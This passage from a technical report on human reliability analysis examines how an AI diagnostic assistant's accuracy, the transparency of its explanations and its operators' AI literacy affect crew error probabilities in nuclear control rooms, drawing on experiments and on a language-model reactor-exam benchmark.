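Since nobody has measured the inputs, Hildebrandt suggests starting with pessimistic values and checking whether the assistant still helps. This precaution is sensible, but almost any assistant would fail the check on a task that crews already do well. With an accuracy of 0.90 and an e₂ of 0.50, the HEP in the example is about 0.055, more than five times the unaided value. It seems more useful to calculate how accurate the assistant would need to be to help.

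The four branches also leave out the case where the assistant gives no answer. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an operator assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that asked for more information when a scenario was ambiguous. If the 95% accurate assistant did this in four of the five cases per hundred that it would otherwise get wrong, and the crew then performed as well as it does unaided, the HEP would be 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.04 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.30, or about 0.008. This matches the HEP with the 99% accurate assistant, although the 95% accurate assistant gives no more right answers than before. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since ambiguous scenarios are hard for crews too and the exchange takes time.

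### An earlier model of a diagnostic adviser

Engineers used this kind of tree for control rooms long before language models. In *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, Lee, Kim and Seong (2008) modeled a reactor operator assisted by a fault diagnosis system. In their scenario, a steam generator tube ruptures while a shared fault has disabled the sensors for reactor coolant pressure. The reactor does not shut down automatically, so the operator has to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.

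Lee and colleagues treat the operator's expertise and stress as performance shaping factors, which change the error probabilities. They treat the accuracy of the diagnosis system as a branch. Their equation for the operator's diagnosis is:

P(correct) = b × [f + (1 − f) × q] + (1 − b) × f × r

Here b is the probability that the operator would be right alone, and f is the probability that the system is right. An operator who would be right alone keeps that diagnosis despite wrong advice with probability q. An operator who would be wrong alone switches to the system's right answer with probability r. In the earlier formula, e₁ is then (1 − b) × (1 − r), and e₂ is 1 − b × q.

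Lee and colleagues had no data on f, q or r. They assumed that q and r were both 50% for a skilled operator and 30% for a novice, and tried three levels of accuracy. These are the resulting probabilities of failing to shut the reactor down, when the diagnosis system is the only aid:

| Accuracy of the diagnosis system | Skilled operator | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| no system | 0.0174 | 0.0233 |
| 99.9% | 0.0140 | 0.0181 |
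| 99% | 0.0166 | 0.0221 |
| 95% | 0.0292 | 0.0381 |

At 95% accuracy, the system raises a skilled operator's chance of failure by two-thirds. Interpolating between the last two rows puts the break-even accuracy at about 98.7% for both operators. This depends heavily on the assumption that a skilled operator gives up a correct diagnosis half the time when the system disagrees. The model also assumes a single operator, whereas a real control room has several who can check one another.

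An equation of the same form appears in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), along with an analysis of ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgments. In some datasets, doctors looked for skin cancer or for lesions during colonoscopies. In others, people judged whether videos were deepfakes, whether news headlines were true or whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted people, those who were right kept their answer in 80% of cases, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer in only 34%.

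These people were more stubborn than the operators Lee and colleagues had imagined. With their rates and an unaided HEP of 0.01, e₁ would be 0.0066 and e₂ about 0.21, giving a break-even accuracy of about 98.3%. The match with the invented example is a coincidence, and there is little reason to think a reactor crew would respond to advice as these people did.

The advice was wrong 23% of the time but still helped people on balance, because they often made mistakes on their own. Berger and colleagues' results imply that right advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 5.3. With effects of that size, an AI that was right only half the time would have left their accuracy roughly unchanged. The accuracy an assistant needs therefore depends on how well people do without it. Trained crews often do very well unaided, so they would probably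 need a more accurate assistant.

### When the crew and the assistant make the same mistake

The value of e₂ has to describe the events in which the assistant is wrong, which may also be harder than average for the crew. Hildebrandt points out that the operator and the AI are not independent, because they work from the same plant data. A failed sensor could mislead both.

Berger and colleagues' data contain a sign of this. They also tested a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides when the two answers differ. The second person gave the right answer 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. Many of the cases that were difficult for the AI seem to have been difficult for people too. An analyst who calculated e₂ from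 the crew's average unaided HEP would therefore underestimate it.

Treating the assistant as a separate safety barrier would be a larger mistake. Process engineers often use layer of protection analysis, in which an accident happens only if several independent barriers all fail. For the gas-liquid separator, Wen multiplies failure probabilities of 0.01 for the control system, 0.1 for the operator's response, 0.01 for the automatic safety system and 0.01 for manual shutdown. The result is 0.1 in a million, far below the 8 to 110 in a million from Wen's Bayesian network, though the network also uses different inputs.

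If an analyst treated a 95% accurate assistant and a crew with an HEP of 0.01 as two such barriers, the chance that both failed would be 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. With the invented values, the four-branch formula gives about 0.020, 40 times as high. A failed barrier normally leaves the others unchanged, but wrong advice makes the crew more likely to fail.

### What a multiplier or a base probability would lose

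An analyst who wants to stay within SPAR-H could look for a multiplier that gives the same result as the tree. In the invented example, 95% accuracy corresponds to a multiplier of 2, but only for an unaided HEP of 0.01. The next table varies the difficulty of the task and keeps the assistant and the crew's habits the same. It assumes that correct advice halves the crew's HEP and that, when the advice is wrong, the crew accepts it 29% of the time and otherwise fails at its unaided rate.

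| Unaided HEP | e₁ | e₂ | HEP at 95% accuracy | Equivalent multiplier | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.29 | 0.015 | 15 | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.020 | 2 | 98.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.066 | 0.66 | 84% |

The same assistant makes failure 15 times as likely on the easiest task and a third less likely on the hardest. No single multiplier for "95% accurate" could produce all three results in the table. The table probably overstates the assistant's benefit on hard tasks, where its accuracy may be lower, but varying a by task would only make a fixed multiplier less suitable.

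SPAR-H works better when applied within each branch, because this keeps good and bad advice separate. With a nominal HEP of 0.01 for diagnosis, the analyst could rate the interface as "good" when the advice is right, which gives an e₁ of 0.005, and as "missing or misleading" when it is wrong, which gives an e₂ of 0.5. The break-even accuracy is then about 99%.

IDHEAS-ECA has a factor that sounds as if it were made for the problem, information availability and reliability. The NRC divides unreliable information into four levels, each with a base HEP for failures of understanding and decisionmaking:

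| Level | Examples | Base HEP |
|---|---|---|
| low | personnel know that the source may be temporarily unreliable | 0.01 |
| moderate | the source could be unreliable and personnel probably recognize this; key information conflicts | 0.05 |
| high | key information is highly uncertain | 0.1 |
| extreme | key information is misleading or inaccurate | 0.3 |

The first two levels depend partly on what personnel know about the source, while the last describes information that is actually wrong, so the levels do not correspond to any share of wrong answers. A confident assistant with 95% accuracy could fit the lowest level before an event and the highest level during one. If the analyst chose the highest level for the whole task, the calculation would treat every answer as wrong, while choosing the lowest would leave out what happens when a crew believes a false diagnosis.

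The analyst can again use the values inside the branches. For a crew that otherwise faces no difficulty, the base HEP for understanding is 0.001 after right advice and 0.3 after wrong advice. At 95% accuracy the result is about 0.016, between the two lowest levels. The HEP without an assistant is also 0.001, because IDHEAS-ECA does not lower the HEP for good advice in an easy task. The break-even accuracy is therefore 100%, and even one wrong answer in a million would make the HEP higher with the assistant than without it. When IDHEAS-ECA is used to decide whether to install an assistant, this assumption partly determines the answer.

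### A language model takes the reactor operator examination

All these calculations need a value for a. One of the most detailed measurements from the nuclear field comes from *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, July 2026), which tested a language model on the Generic Fundamentals Examination. The NRC used this exam until 2021 as one part of licensing reactor operators. Its four-choice questions cover components, reactor theory and thermodynamics, and the pass mark is 80%.

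Hwang and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, which Google has released for anyone to download, on 697 questions from 14 exam papers dated 2015 to 2021. Half the papers were for pressurized-water reactors and half for boiling-water reactors. The researchers chose a model that fits on a single workstation because nuclear operators often cannot send plant information to an outside company's servers. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest models would do.

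Hwang and colleagues tested the model in eight configurations. In some, they trained it further on 3,577 questions from the NRC's question bank, with explanations written by a stronger model. In most, a search program supplied passages from US Department of Energy handbooks, split either into fixed-length pieces or at section headings. In two configurations, the training material also included such passages.

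| Training | Handbook passages | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| none | fixed length | 62.3% | 0 of 14 |
| none | by section | 64.6% | 0 of 14 |
| questions and explanations | none | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
| questions and explanations | fixed length | 79.8% | 8 of 14 |
| questions and explanations | by section | 77.6% | 5 of 14 |
| the same, with passages | fixed length | 77.5% | 5 of 14 |
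| the same, with passages | by section | 75.5% | 4 of 14 |

The best configuration scored just below the pass mark overall (95% confidence interval 76.6% to 82.6%). Some training questions closely resembled examination questions, but excluding the examination questions most likely to be affected hardly changed the score.

An examination score is not an error probability, for a language model or for a person, so 0.80 does not belong in the formula. With the invented values for e₁ and e₂, it would give an HEP of 0.064, more than six times the unaided value. People need only 80% to pass the same examination, and no analyst would conclude from this that a newly licensed operator fails at one plant task in five.

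The examination doesn't test much of what a crew needs to know in an accident. Hwang and colleagues stress that it leaves out emergency operating procedures, technical specifications (the operating limits in a plant's license) and anything specific to one site. A crew dealing with a ruptured tube needs to know which of its own steam generators is leaking and which procedure applies. Each examination question also supplies the relevant facts and four possible answers, one of them correct, so guessing alone would score 25%. In an accident, there is no list of options, and some of the readings may be false.

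Accuracy also varied widely between types of question. The best configuration answered 82.5% of the text-only questions correctly, but only 68.4% of those with a figure. Its scores on individual exam papers ranged from 68% to 88%. Training helped much less on the lowest-scoring paper, from 2015, than on the others, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to topics missing from the training questions. They warn that an assistant may sound just as confident on topics missing from its training. An analyst needs the accuracy for the event in the risk model, which could be well above or below the average.

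Measuring *a* for one type of event would take many test cases. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant exceeds the 98.3% break-even point in the invented example, a tester would need about 175 independent cases with no wrong answers.

The GPT-4o assistant on the reactor testbed worked on a task closer to operations. It read live sensor values, cited them correctly and noticed impossible readings such as negative flow rates. These abilities are useful, but the description is qualitative and does not include the share of answers that were correct.

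### Experiments on people who receive advice

Even a good measurement of a would leave e₁ and e₂ unknown. To estimate them, an experimenter has to give operators both right and wrong advice and record how often they fail after each. Several recent experiments do part of this.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) tested combinations of alarm displays, digital procedures and AI decision support in a simulated control room. In scenarios of low to moderate complexity, the AI support improved decisions and shortened response times. This is encouraging evidence from a realistic setting. But the overall improvement corresponds to the left side of the formula, for one assistant at its particular level of accuracy. Without separate results for right and wrong advice, an analyst cannot work out how a less accurate assistant would affect people's performance.

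*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses the same four outcomes as the event tree. Cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point and 1,592 members of the general public identified airplanes with the help of an algorithm. The general public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

The 9% of trials can be converted to an acceptance rate only if we know how often the advice was wrong. If it was wrong in half of all trials, people accepted 18% of the wrong advice, but if it was wrong in a fifth, they accepted 45%. These rates would give very different values of e₂ in the formula. The finding that people rejected correct advice more often calls for the same caution, because the number of chances to do so depends on how often the advice was correct.

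In one experiment in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), 33 participants saw an AI system detect people at three levels of accuracy: perfect, with some people missed, and with both misses and false alarms. HRA needs this kind of comparison, but the study is about how people judge the system. A low opinion of an assistant may make operators more careful with its advice, or may lead them to ignore it when it is right, so that opinion does not translate into a value for e₁ or e₂.

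## Explanation quality and interface transparency

Transparency is how far an interface shows what the system is doing, what information it is using and how confident it is. For example, when an assistant reports a ruptured tube in steam generator B, its screen may also show which sensors it has read, how old the readings are and its confidence in the diagnosis. Explanation quality is how well the assistant's reasons help the crew judge whether the diagnosis is right. In this case, the reasons might be that radiation has risen in the steam line from generator B while pressure inside the containment building has stayed normal.

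An assistant can do well on explanation quality and badly on interface transparency, or the reverse. It may have a detailed status screen but give a weak reason such as "the pattern matches a tube rupture", or it may present an excellent argument in a bare chat window. Engineers determine most of an interface's transparency during design, so an analyst can examine it before anything goes wrong. Explanation quality varies between answers because a language model writes a new explanation for each one.

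The literature often merges explanation quality with interface transparency. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) treats "automation transparency" as another name for explainable AI. The Nuclear AI Wiki's communication quality factor is broader still, covering "the clarity and specificity of AI outputs" and how well reasoned the advice is, with a link to interface design. A low rating on this factor could therefore mean unclear wording, a missing reason, vague advice or a poorly designed interface, each of which has a different remedy. It seems better to rate transparency and explanation quality separately and drop communication quality.

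### Seeing into the system and seeing through it

"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings in engineering. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls them seeing-into and seeing-through. Seeing-into transparency lets operators observe the automation's goals, activities, inner workings and performance. With seeing-through transparency, the automation works so smoothly that operators do not notice it, as a surgeon using a good remote-controlled robot might forget it is there.

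MCAS, the system involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, was a seeing-through design. Boeing assumed that it would work in the background without the pilots' involvement, and left it out of the flight crew's manual. Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude from the crashes that hidden automation is always wrong, since electronic stability control in cars also works silently and saves thousands of lives a year.

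Bye uses the same two labels differently. For Bye, seeing-into means explaining the automation itself, which is probably impossible for a black-box AI system. Seeing-through means explaining its function or use, including "the reasons and underlying judgement for the conclusions", and Bye thinks this may be achievable. In the original sense, an assistant that gives its reasons is not a seeing-through design, because it draws attention to itself. If a rating form used "seeing-through" without defining it, raters could give opposite answers about the same screen.

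Skraaning and colleagues have a better name for what Bye describes, "attainable comprehension". It falls between full comprehension, where operators understand the automation's inner workings, and minimal comprehension, where the automation is invisible. Operators get a simplified rationale that lets them justify trusting an otherwise opaque system, which is about the most a language model could offer a crew.

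The model also writes the rationale, which may not describe how it arrived at its answer. This may matter less for diagnosis, because the crew needs to know whether a tube has ruptured and can check a statement about steam-line radiation against the instruments, whether or not that reading influenced the model. The crew cannot check a reason that refers only to the model, such as its similarity score for past events.

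### Levels that an analyst could assign

Cheng and colleagues discuss three degrees of transparency but assign them no multipliers. Many experimenters use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model from US military research, which also has three levels. The two scales roughly correspond, and the last column applies them to a hypothetical diagnosis.

| Degree in Cheng and colleagues | Content | Nearest SAT level | Example |
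|---|---|---|---|
| minimal | basic functional details | 1: goals and intended action | "Tube rupture, generator B" |
| moderate | more about the automation's processes | 2: adds the reasoning | adds the readings that support the diagnosis |
| high | comprehensive, including goals, reasoning, projected outcomes and uncertainty | 3: adds projected outcomes, often with uncertainty | adds the expected fall in pressure and the assistant's confidence |

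Both scales include explanations from the second level up, so an analyst who also rated explanation quality would count explanations twice. The scales are also cumulative, so an interface that shows the assistant's confidence but gives no reasons has no obvious place on either.

Designers apply the SAT levels inconsistently. Skraaning and colleagues found the same kind of information at different levels in different interfaces, even among researchers at the facility that developed the model. Two HRA analysts are therefore unlikely to agree on what belongs at level 2.

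Analysts would probably agree more often if they ticked off what the screen contains. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, describe a display that could serve as a template. It shows the leading diagnosis, and operators can open a list of other candidates with a confidence level for each. It also presents:

- the plant systems and variables behind a diagnosis, with how much each contributed
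- the conditions for entering the matching procedure, beside the current readings
- the time left before the reactor would shut down automatically
- a check on whether faulty sensors could explain the symptoms

An analyst can check whether each item is present in a few minutes, but deciding how to count information that operators have to open is harder. Cho and Lee arrange this information in three levels of detail, but they don't test their design on operators. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, ran an experiment in which people choosing uncrewed vehicles could decide whether to see a fuller display. They chose it on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult. Giving full credit for a hidden panel assumes that crews open it, which an analyst could test by watching a few simulator sessions.

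Explanation quality has no comparable scale. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, note that there is no consensus on what makes an explanation good. A usable scale could start by asking, for a sample of the assistant's answers, whether the reasons refer to readings that the crew can check, whether the statements are true, and whether they favor the assistant's diagnosis over the main alternative.

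Suppose the assistant wrongly diagnoses a broken pipe inside containment and cites falling pressure and water level in the reactor circuit. These reasons are true and easy to verify, so they meet the first two tests, but they fail the third because a ruptured steam generator tube would cause the same symptoms. Analysts who don't know the plant could easily miss this and rate the explanation as good. Nobody appears to have tested how closely two analysts' ratings would agree.

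The second question also overlaps with advice accuracy, since wrong diagnoses will often come with false statements. If the event tree already has a branch for accuracy, the analyst should therefore rate explanations of right and wrong answers separately. Otherwise, the analysis could count wrong answers twice, once in the event tree and again in a low average rating for explanation quality.

### Licensed crews in the Halden simulator

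The best evidence on transparency from nuclear power predates language models. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in the Halden research program's full-scope plant simulator in Norway, which reproduces the whole control room.

The first two experiments dealt with automation of individual components, such as controllers and protective interlocks. The more transparent interfaces showed automatic activity next to the component on the display, had extra displays for controllers and programs, and announced what the automation was doing. According to the summary in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), crews using these interfaces responded faster to disturbances, detected more process deviations,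 achieved more of their goals and found the tasks less complex.

One comparison in the second experiment comes close to testing explanation quality. Some crews heard only which equipment had failed, while others also heard why. Those who heard why reported better situation awareness. But the crews rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, which van de Merwe and colleagues suspect measures people's confidence in their understanding more than the understanding itself. An explanation that made operators more confident but no better informed would also have raised the score.

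In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out procedures across the whole plant during a cold start-up. Separate displays showed which part of the sequence it was executing, what it had done and any alerts. This time, transparency did not improve situation awareness, workload or goal achievement. Crews with the extra displays detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often.

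Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Another possible explanation is that transparency may help less with agents in general. The experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so its results cannot separate this explanation from the first two.

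Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle to agents. An AI assistant that only gives advice falls between the two cases. It does not operate the plant, so the crew has no agent to supervise. But operators will often read its answers in a separate window, away from the valves and gauges the answers refer to. If the location of the information caused the problem, a long explanation in a chat window could do the same harm.

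### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments published up to January 2021. The Halden study was the only nuclear one. More than half were military, and 12 used students or other people without expertise in the task. In six of the experiments, people responded to proposals from an automated system, which is the closest match to AI advice. Three of these found that transparency helped people both accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones. None found a change in workload. In one, airline pilots who saw more of the system's reasoning checked its proposals less.

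These results are encouraging, and the three positive experiments distinguished between correct and incorrect advice, as HRA requires. But each level of transparency in those experiments added information to the previous one. The experiments therefore show that the fuller display worked better, but not whether the reasons, the forecasts or the uncertainty information made the difference.

Cheng and colleagues also report that a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens found that transparency increased trust, improved situation awareness and shortened response times, but could raise mental workload and so reduce effectiveness when the automation failed. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites the same meta-analysis among reviews that found more accurate use of automation "without costs to decision time or perceived workload". Because the two accounts differ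 on whether transparency can raise workload, neither is a good basis for a workload penalty.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* is less favorable. It pooled ten studies of task performance and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Transparency may have no effect, or it may help in some tasks and hurt in others. In the second case, a single average effect would be wrong for an HRA method.

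### More right advice accepted, no more wrong advice rejected

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which 131 students decided which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. An automated recommender suggested one vehicle for each mission and was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the display showed little more than how heavily the recommender weighted travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the recommender rated higher on each criterion, with bar graphs of the scores and of each environmental factor used.

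The fuller display made the recommender's mistakes visible. If the recommender overlooked rain on the route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, and if it miscalculated the effect of rain, the display showed the wrong number. Students who rejected the advice every time they saw a mistake would have rejected some correct advice, because on a tenth of the missions with correct advice the recommender made an error that did not affect the choice. A language model's correct diagnosis can also contain a harmless error.

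With the fuller display, students accepted clearly more of the right advice but rejected no more of the wrong advice, even though the display showed the evidence against it. They also decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the recommender more. Overall accuracy rose because most of the advice was right, so reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden the lack of improvement in rejecting wrong advice.

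Half of the students also saw whether the recommender was "highly" confident, which meant 90%, or "somewhat" confident, which meant 60%. This had no overall effect. When confidence was lower, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, pilots used an aid whose low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, and displaying its confidence reduced over-reliance. A confidence display is useful only if low confidence actually indicates wrong answers, so an analyst would need to know how often the assistant is right at each level of confidence it reports.

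More recent results are mixed. In two further experiments on the same kind of task, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people decided faster with a fixed, fuller display, but no more accurately. The first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* had 73 participants, which made it very likely to detect an effect of the size the group had found before. When the researchers pooled their work to date, higher transparency still improved accuracy.

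*Transparent systems, opaque results* examines trials in which an automated aid recommended the worse of two maneuvers. People with a transparent aid followed the wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people without one. The difference was not statistically significant. Based on the reported standard errors, the data are compatible with transparency changing over-reliance by anything from a decrease of about 8 percentage points to an increase of about 26. That range is too wide to support either a benefit or a penalty for transparency in HRA.

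Two other experiments suggest that the effect depends on who is reading and how long they have. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), more transparency improved accuracy only for people with better control of their attention. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. Transparency helped but did not cancel the harm from the shorter limit. Control room crews usually have minutes to decide, but they also have far more to read.

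### Showing the evidence before the answer

Srivastava and colleagues tested a different kind of transparency and got a different result on wrong advice. Participants played a mission commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. They judged a proposed trajectory from six charts, saw whether an AI agreed, and then made a final decision. Some participants saw the conditions for the landing (satellite positions, dust storms and the entry angle) before the charts, while the others started with the charts.

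The experiment had two phases of 90 participants each. In the first, the AI was always right. In the second, it was right 60% of the time and failed under particular weather conditions, which participants had to discover for themselves. Those who knew more about the conditions agreed less often with the AI when it was wrong, a statistically significant effect, with agreement falling toward 40%. They tended to agree more often when it was right. They also reported more effort and mental demand.

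Transparency reduced over-reliance in this experiment but increased workload. However, Srivastava and colleagues provided transparency by showing participants the conditions before the AI's opinion, not by explaining the AI. Participants also saw the AI's assessment of those conditions, which was always correct. The equivalent in a control room would be a crew that reads its own instruments before asking the assistant. Crews already have those instruments, so the participants who started without seeing the conditions resemble a crew that consults the assistant first and looks at the panels later, if at all. The experiment therefore supports a rule that crews read their instruments first more than it supports longer explanations.

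Explanations might reduce over-reliance more if they give operators information about the plant rather than about the assistant's reasoning. Operators can use plant information to find the right diagnosis on their own, while information about the reasoning mostly helps them follow the assistant's argument. If the assistant wrongly diagnoses a broken pipe, the single line "steam-line radiation: rising" may help operators more than a page on why the assistant thinks a pipe has broken. This is an inference from experiments with very different tasks, and a simulator study could test it directly.

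### A factor with two directions

Under a conventional performance shaping factor, "good" explanations would get a multiplier below 1 and "poor" ones a multiplier above 1, on the assumption that more explanation means fewer errors. That assumption is plausible when the advice is right, because reasons that match the instrument readings let a crew confirm the diagnosis quickly and make the crew less likely to dismiss it.

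When an assistant's advice is wrong, the reasons it gives may expose the mistake, for example by citing a reading that the crew can see is false. They may also make the mistake more convincing and discourage the crew from checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that people with more transparent automation checked less and decided faster without making more accurate decisions. Greater trust is one likely reason, since people who trust an assistant more may see less need to check it.

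The factor should therefore have one value for right advice and another for wrong advice, matching the branches of the event tree. The evidence for lowering the value for right advice is reasonably good. For wrong advice, the three positive experiments in the review and the Mars experiment suggest a benefit, the large vehicle experiment suggests no effect, and the maneuver experiment weakly suggests harm. Until someone tests the specific assistant, an analyst could leave the value for wrong advice unchanged and then check how much the result would worsen if explanations made wrong advice more persuasive.

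Language models may do worse on the second value than the systems in these experiments because their omissions are harder to notice. The vehicle recommender followed a fixed format, so a factor it had missed left a visible gap in the graph. When a fluent paragraph about a broken pipe omits steam-line radiation, readers have to remember that it should have been there. None of these studies shows how a trained crew responds to a wrong diagnosis supported by several well-written reasons. The Mars adviser gave only scripted verdicts, the vehicle recommender's mistakes were planned in advance, and the 17 experiments in the review all predate ChatGPT.

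A fixed format may be the practical solution. If the assistant always has to report the same list of readings for a suspected leak, including those that count against its diagnosis, an omission becomes as easy to see as the missing rain symbol. The students did not catch more errors even when the omission was visible, so a format alone is unlikely to be enough. The crew would also have to check the list.

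### What SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA already cover

SPAR-H's Ergonomics/HMI factor covers transparency roughly. An analyst could rate an opaque assistant as "poor" and a clear one as "good", with multipliers of 10 and 0.5. That twentyfold difference is much larger than the experiments support. The rating also covers the rest of the control room's interface, so the analyst has to choose one level even if the gauges and alarms are excellent and the assistant is opaque.

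Explanation quality fits less well. An analyst might treat a well-written explanation as a good interface and halve the HEP. Applied to the whole task, this would also halve the chance of failure in events where the assistant is wrong, although good writing may make failure more likely in those events. Rating the factor separately within each branch avoids this problem, but the levels don't account for the reasons the assistant gives. A wrong diagnosis would be rated "missing or misleading" whether the assistant gave an elaborate argument for it or none.

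IDHEAS-ECA's factor for system and I&C transparency is a closer match. Unpredictable behavior and hidden failure modes each carry a weight of 2 for failures of understanding, so a base HEP of 0.01 becomes 0.03 when both are present.

A language model would nearly always count as hard to predict, regardless of its interface. A better interface could still reveal its failure modes, for instance by showing that the assistant has lost a sensor or is handling an event outside its tested range. This would lower the HEP from 0.03 to 0.02, which is a modest and believable credit for transparency and needs no new factor.

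This factor does not cover the reasons for a single answer. Other IDHEAS-ECA factors cover parts of explanation quality. Text that is hard to read belongs under the human-system interface, and a false reading quoted in an explanation belongs under information reliability. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the analyst has probably already used the information reliability factor's value for misleading information. The method cannot distinguish a wrong answer with no reasons from the same wrong answer with three convincing reasons.

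## The operator's AI literacy and trust

Two operators who read the same wrong diagnosis, with the same reasons, may respond differently because they differ in AI literacy, meaning what they know about the assistant, or in how far they trust it. Suppose the assistant diagnoses a broken pipe when a tube has ruptured. An operator who remembers from training that it sometimes makes this mistake checks the steam-line radiation, while one who has never seen it make a mistake opens the procedure for a broken pipe.

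### What AI literacy means and how researchers measure it

For an operator, AI literacy is knowledge of what an AI system can do, how it fails and how to check it. Education researchers define it more broadly. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) uses four dimensions: understanding AI, using it, evaluating and creating it, and dealing with its ethics. An operator responding to a leak has little need to create AI or consider its ethics, so a high score on the full scale could partly reflect knowledge that doesn't help in a control room.

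Researchers often measure literacy by asking people to rate themselves. *Four Types of LLM Reliance* uses two questionnaire scales, one with six items. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about listings from the German market, averages three self-ratings from 1 to 5 into an "AI familiarity" score, then expresses each person's score relative to the other participants. A "low" score is therefore low only compared with the rest of the sample, but a level in HRA has to mean the same thing at every plant.

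Self-ratings may also predict behavior poorly. Stein describes cockpit simulations in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not.

A knowledge test could at least be scored against correct answers. It could cover which sensors feed the assistant, what happens when one fails, and which events the developers have tested it on. But an operator who knows that the assistant leaves out readings can still forget to look for them under pressure.

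Stein suggests a more direct approach, which is to insert mistakes into an AI system's output and record how often safety reviewers catch them. Analysts could do the same in a plant simulator by giving crews wrong diagnoses and recording how often they accept them. That rate is almost a direct estimate of e₂, the chance of failure after wrong advice, so an analyst who had it would hardly need a literacy score as well.

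### Experienced operators who are new to the assistant

SPAR-H's Experience/Training factor doesn't capture AI literacy. An operator with twenty years in the control room and recent training on tube ruptures could get the best rating on the day the plant installs an assistant the operator has never used.

Experience and AI literacy protect against some of the same errors. An operator who knows the plant well but knows nothing about language models may still notice that a diagnosis leaves out steam-line radiation. Stein cites two systematic reviews in which experts were less likely than novices to follow wrong automated advice, though not immune. Using separate multipliers for experience and literacy would therefore count some of this protection twice.

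It would be worse to rate Experience/Training as "low" because the crew is unfamiliar with the assistant. The multiplier of 10 would raise the HEP for diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.1 even when the advice is right. If the analyst applied it only after wrong advice, alongside the multiplier of 50 for a misleading interface, the calculated HEP would exceed 1, implying certain failure, which no experiment supports.

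IDHEAS-ECA comes closer to covering AI literacy, with a training attribute for the limits and failure modes of information sources. That attribute has a weight only for failures of detection, so adding a weight for failures of understanding matters more than adding a separate factor for AI literacy.

It also needs levels. Stein argues that people who use AI in safety reviews should know what data the system learned from, on which issues it becomes less reliable and when it is likely to err. Stein compares this to knowing the limits of a safety-analysis code and would make it part of their formal qualification. A report on the website of the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, points out that operators may have to diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge. For a control room assistant, a rating along these lines might look like this:

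| Topic | Low | Nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | cannot say which instruments feed the assistant | knows the inputs and notices when one is missing |
| Failures | has seen only right answers | has met confident wrong answers in the simulator |
| Checking | asks the assistant whether it is sure | looks for readings that would rule the diagnosis out |
| Questions | includes a suspected cause in the question | describes the symptoms without suggesting a cause |

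These levels are illustrative and have no multipliers. An analyst could assign them from training records and a few simulator sessions. Since a plant's licensed operators normally take the same courses, most would get the same level, which would describe the training program more than the individual. That suits HRA, because the risk model has to cover whichever crew is on shift.

### Whether more literate users make fewer errors

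The evidence on AI literacy is clearer about attitudes than about errors. Pan, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *AI literacy and trust*, followed 116 undergraduates in 23 project teams that worked with generative AI for a semester. Students' attitudes to the AI as a teammate ranged from trust through ambivalence to distrust. AI knowledge and the perceived value of AI, which the researchers count as parts of literacy, predicted trust. The link with perceived value is unsurprising, since people tend to trust tools they find valuable. Pan and colleagues also observed that greater literacy could make students hesitant to use AI in future. An analyst cannot infer from either finding whether the more literate students accepted fewer wrong answers.

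Greater AI literacy could make over-reliance worse. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research relevant to language models at nuclear plants, cites a meta-analysis in which people who were more competent with an AI system and understood it better trusted AI more. More trust helps when the advice is right, but literacy helps with wrong advice only if people also learn when to withhold their trust.

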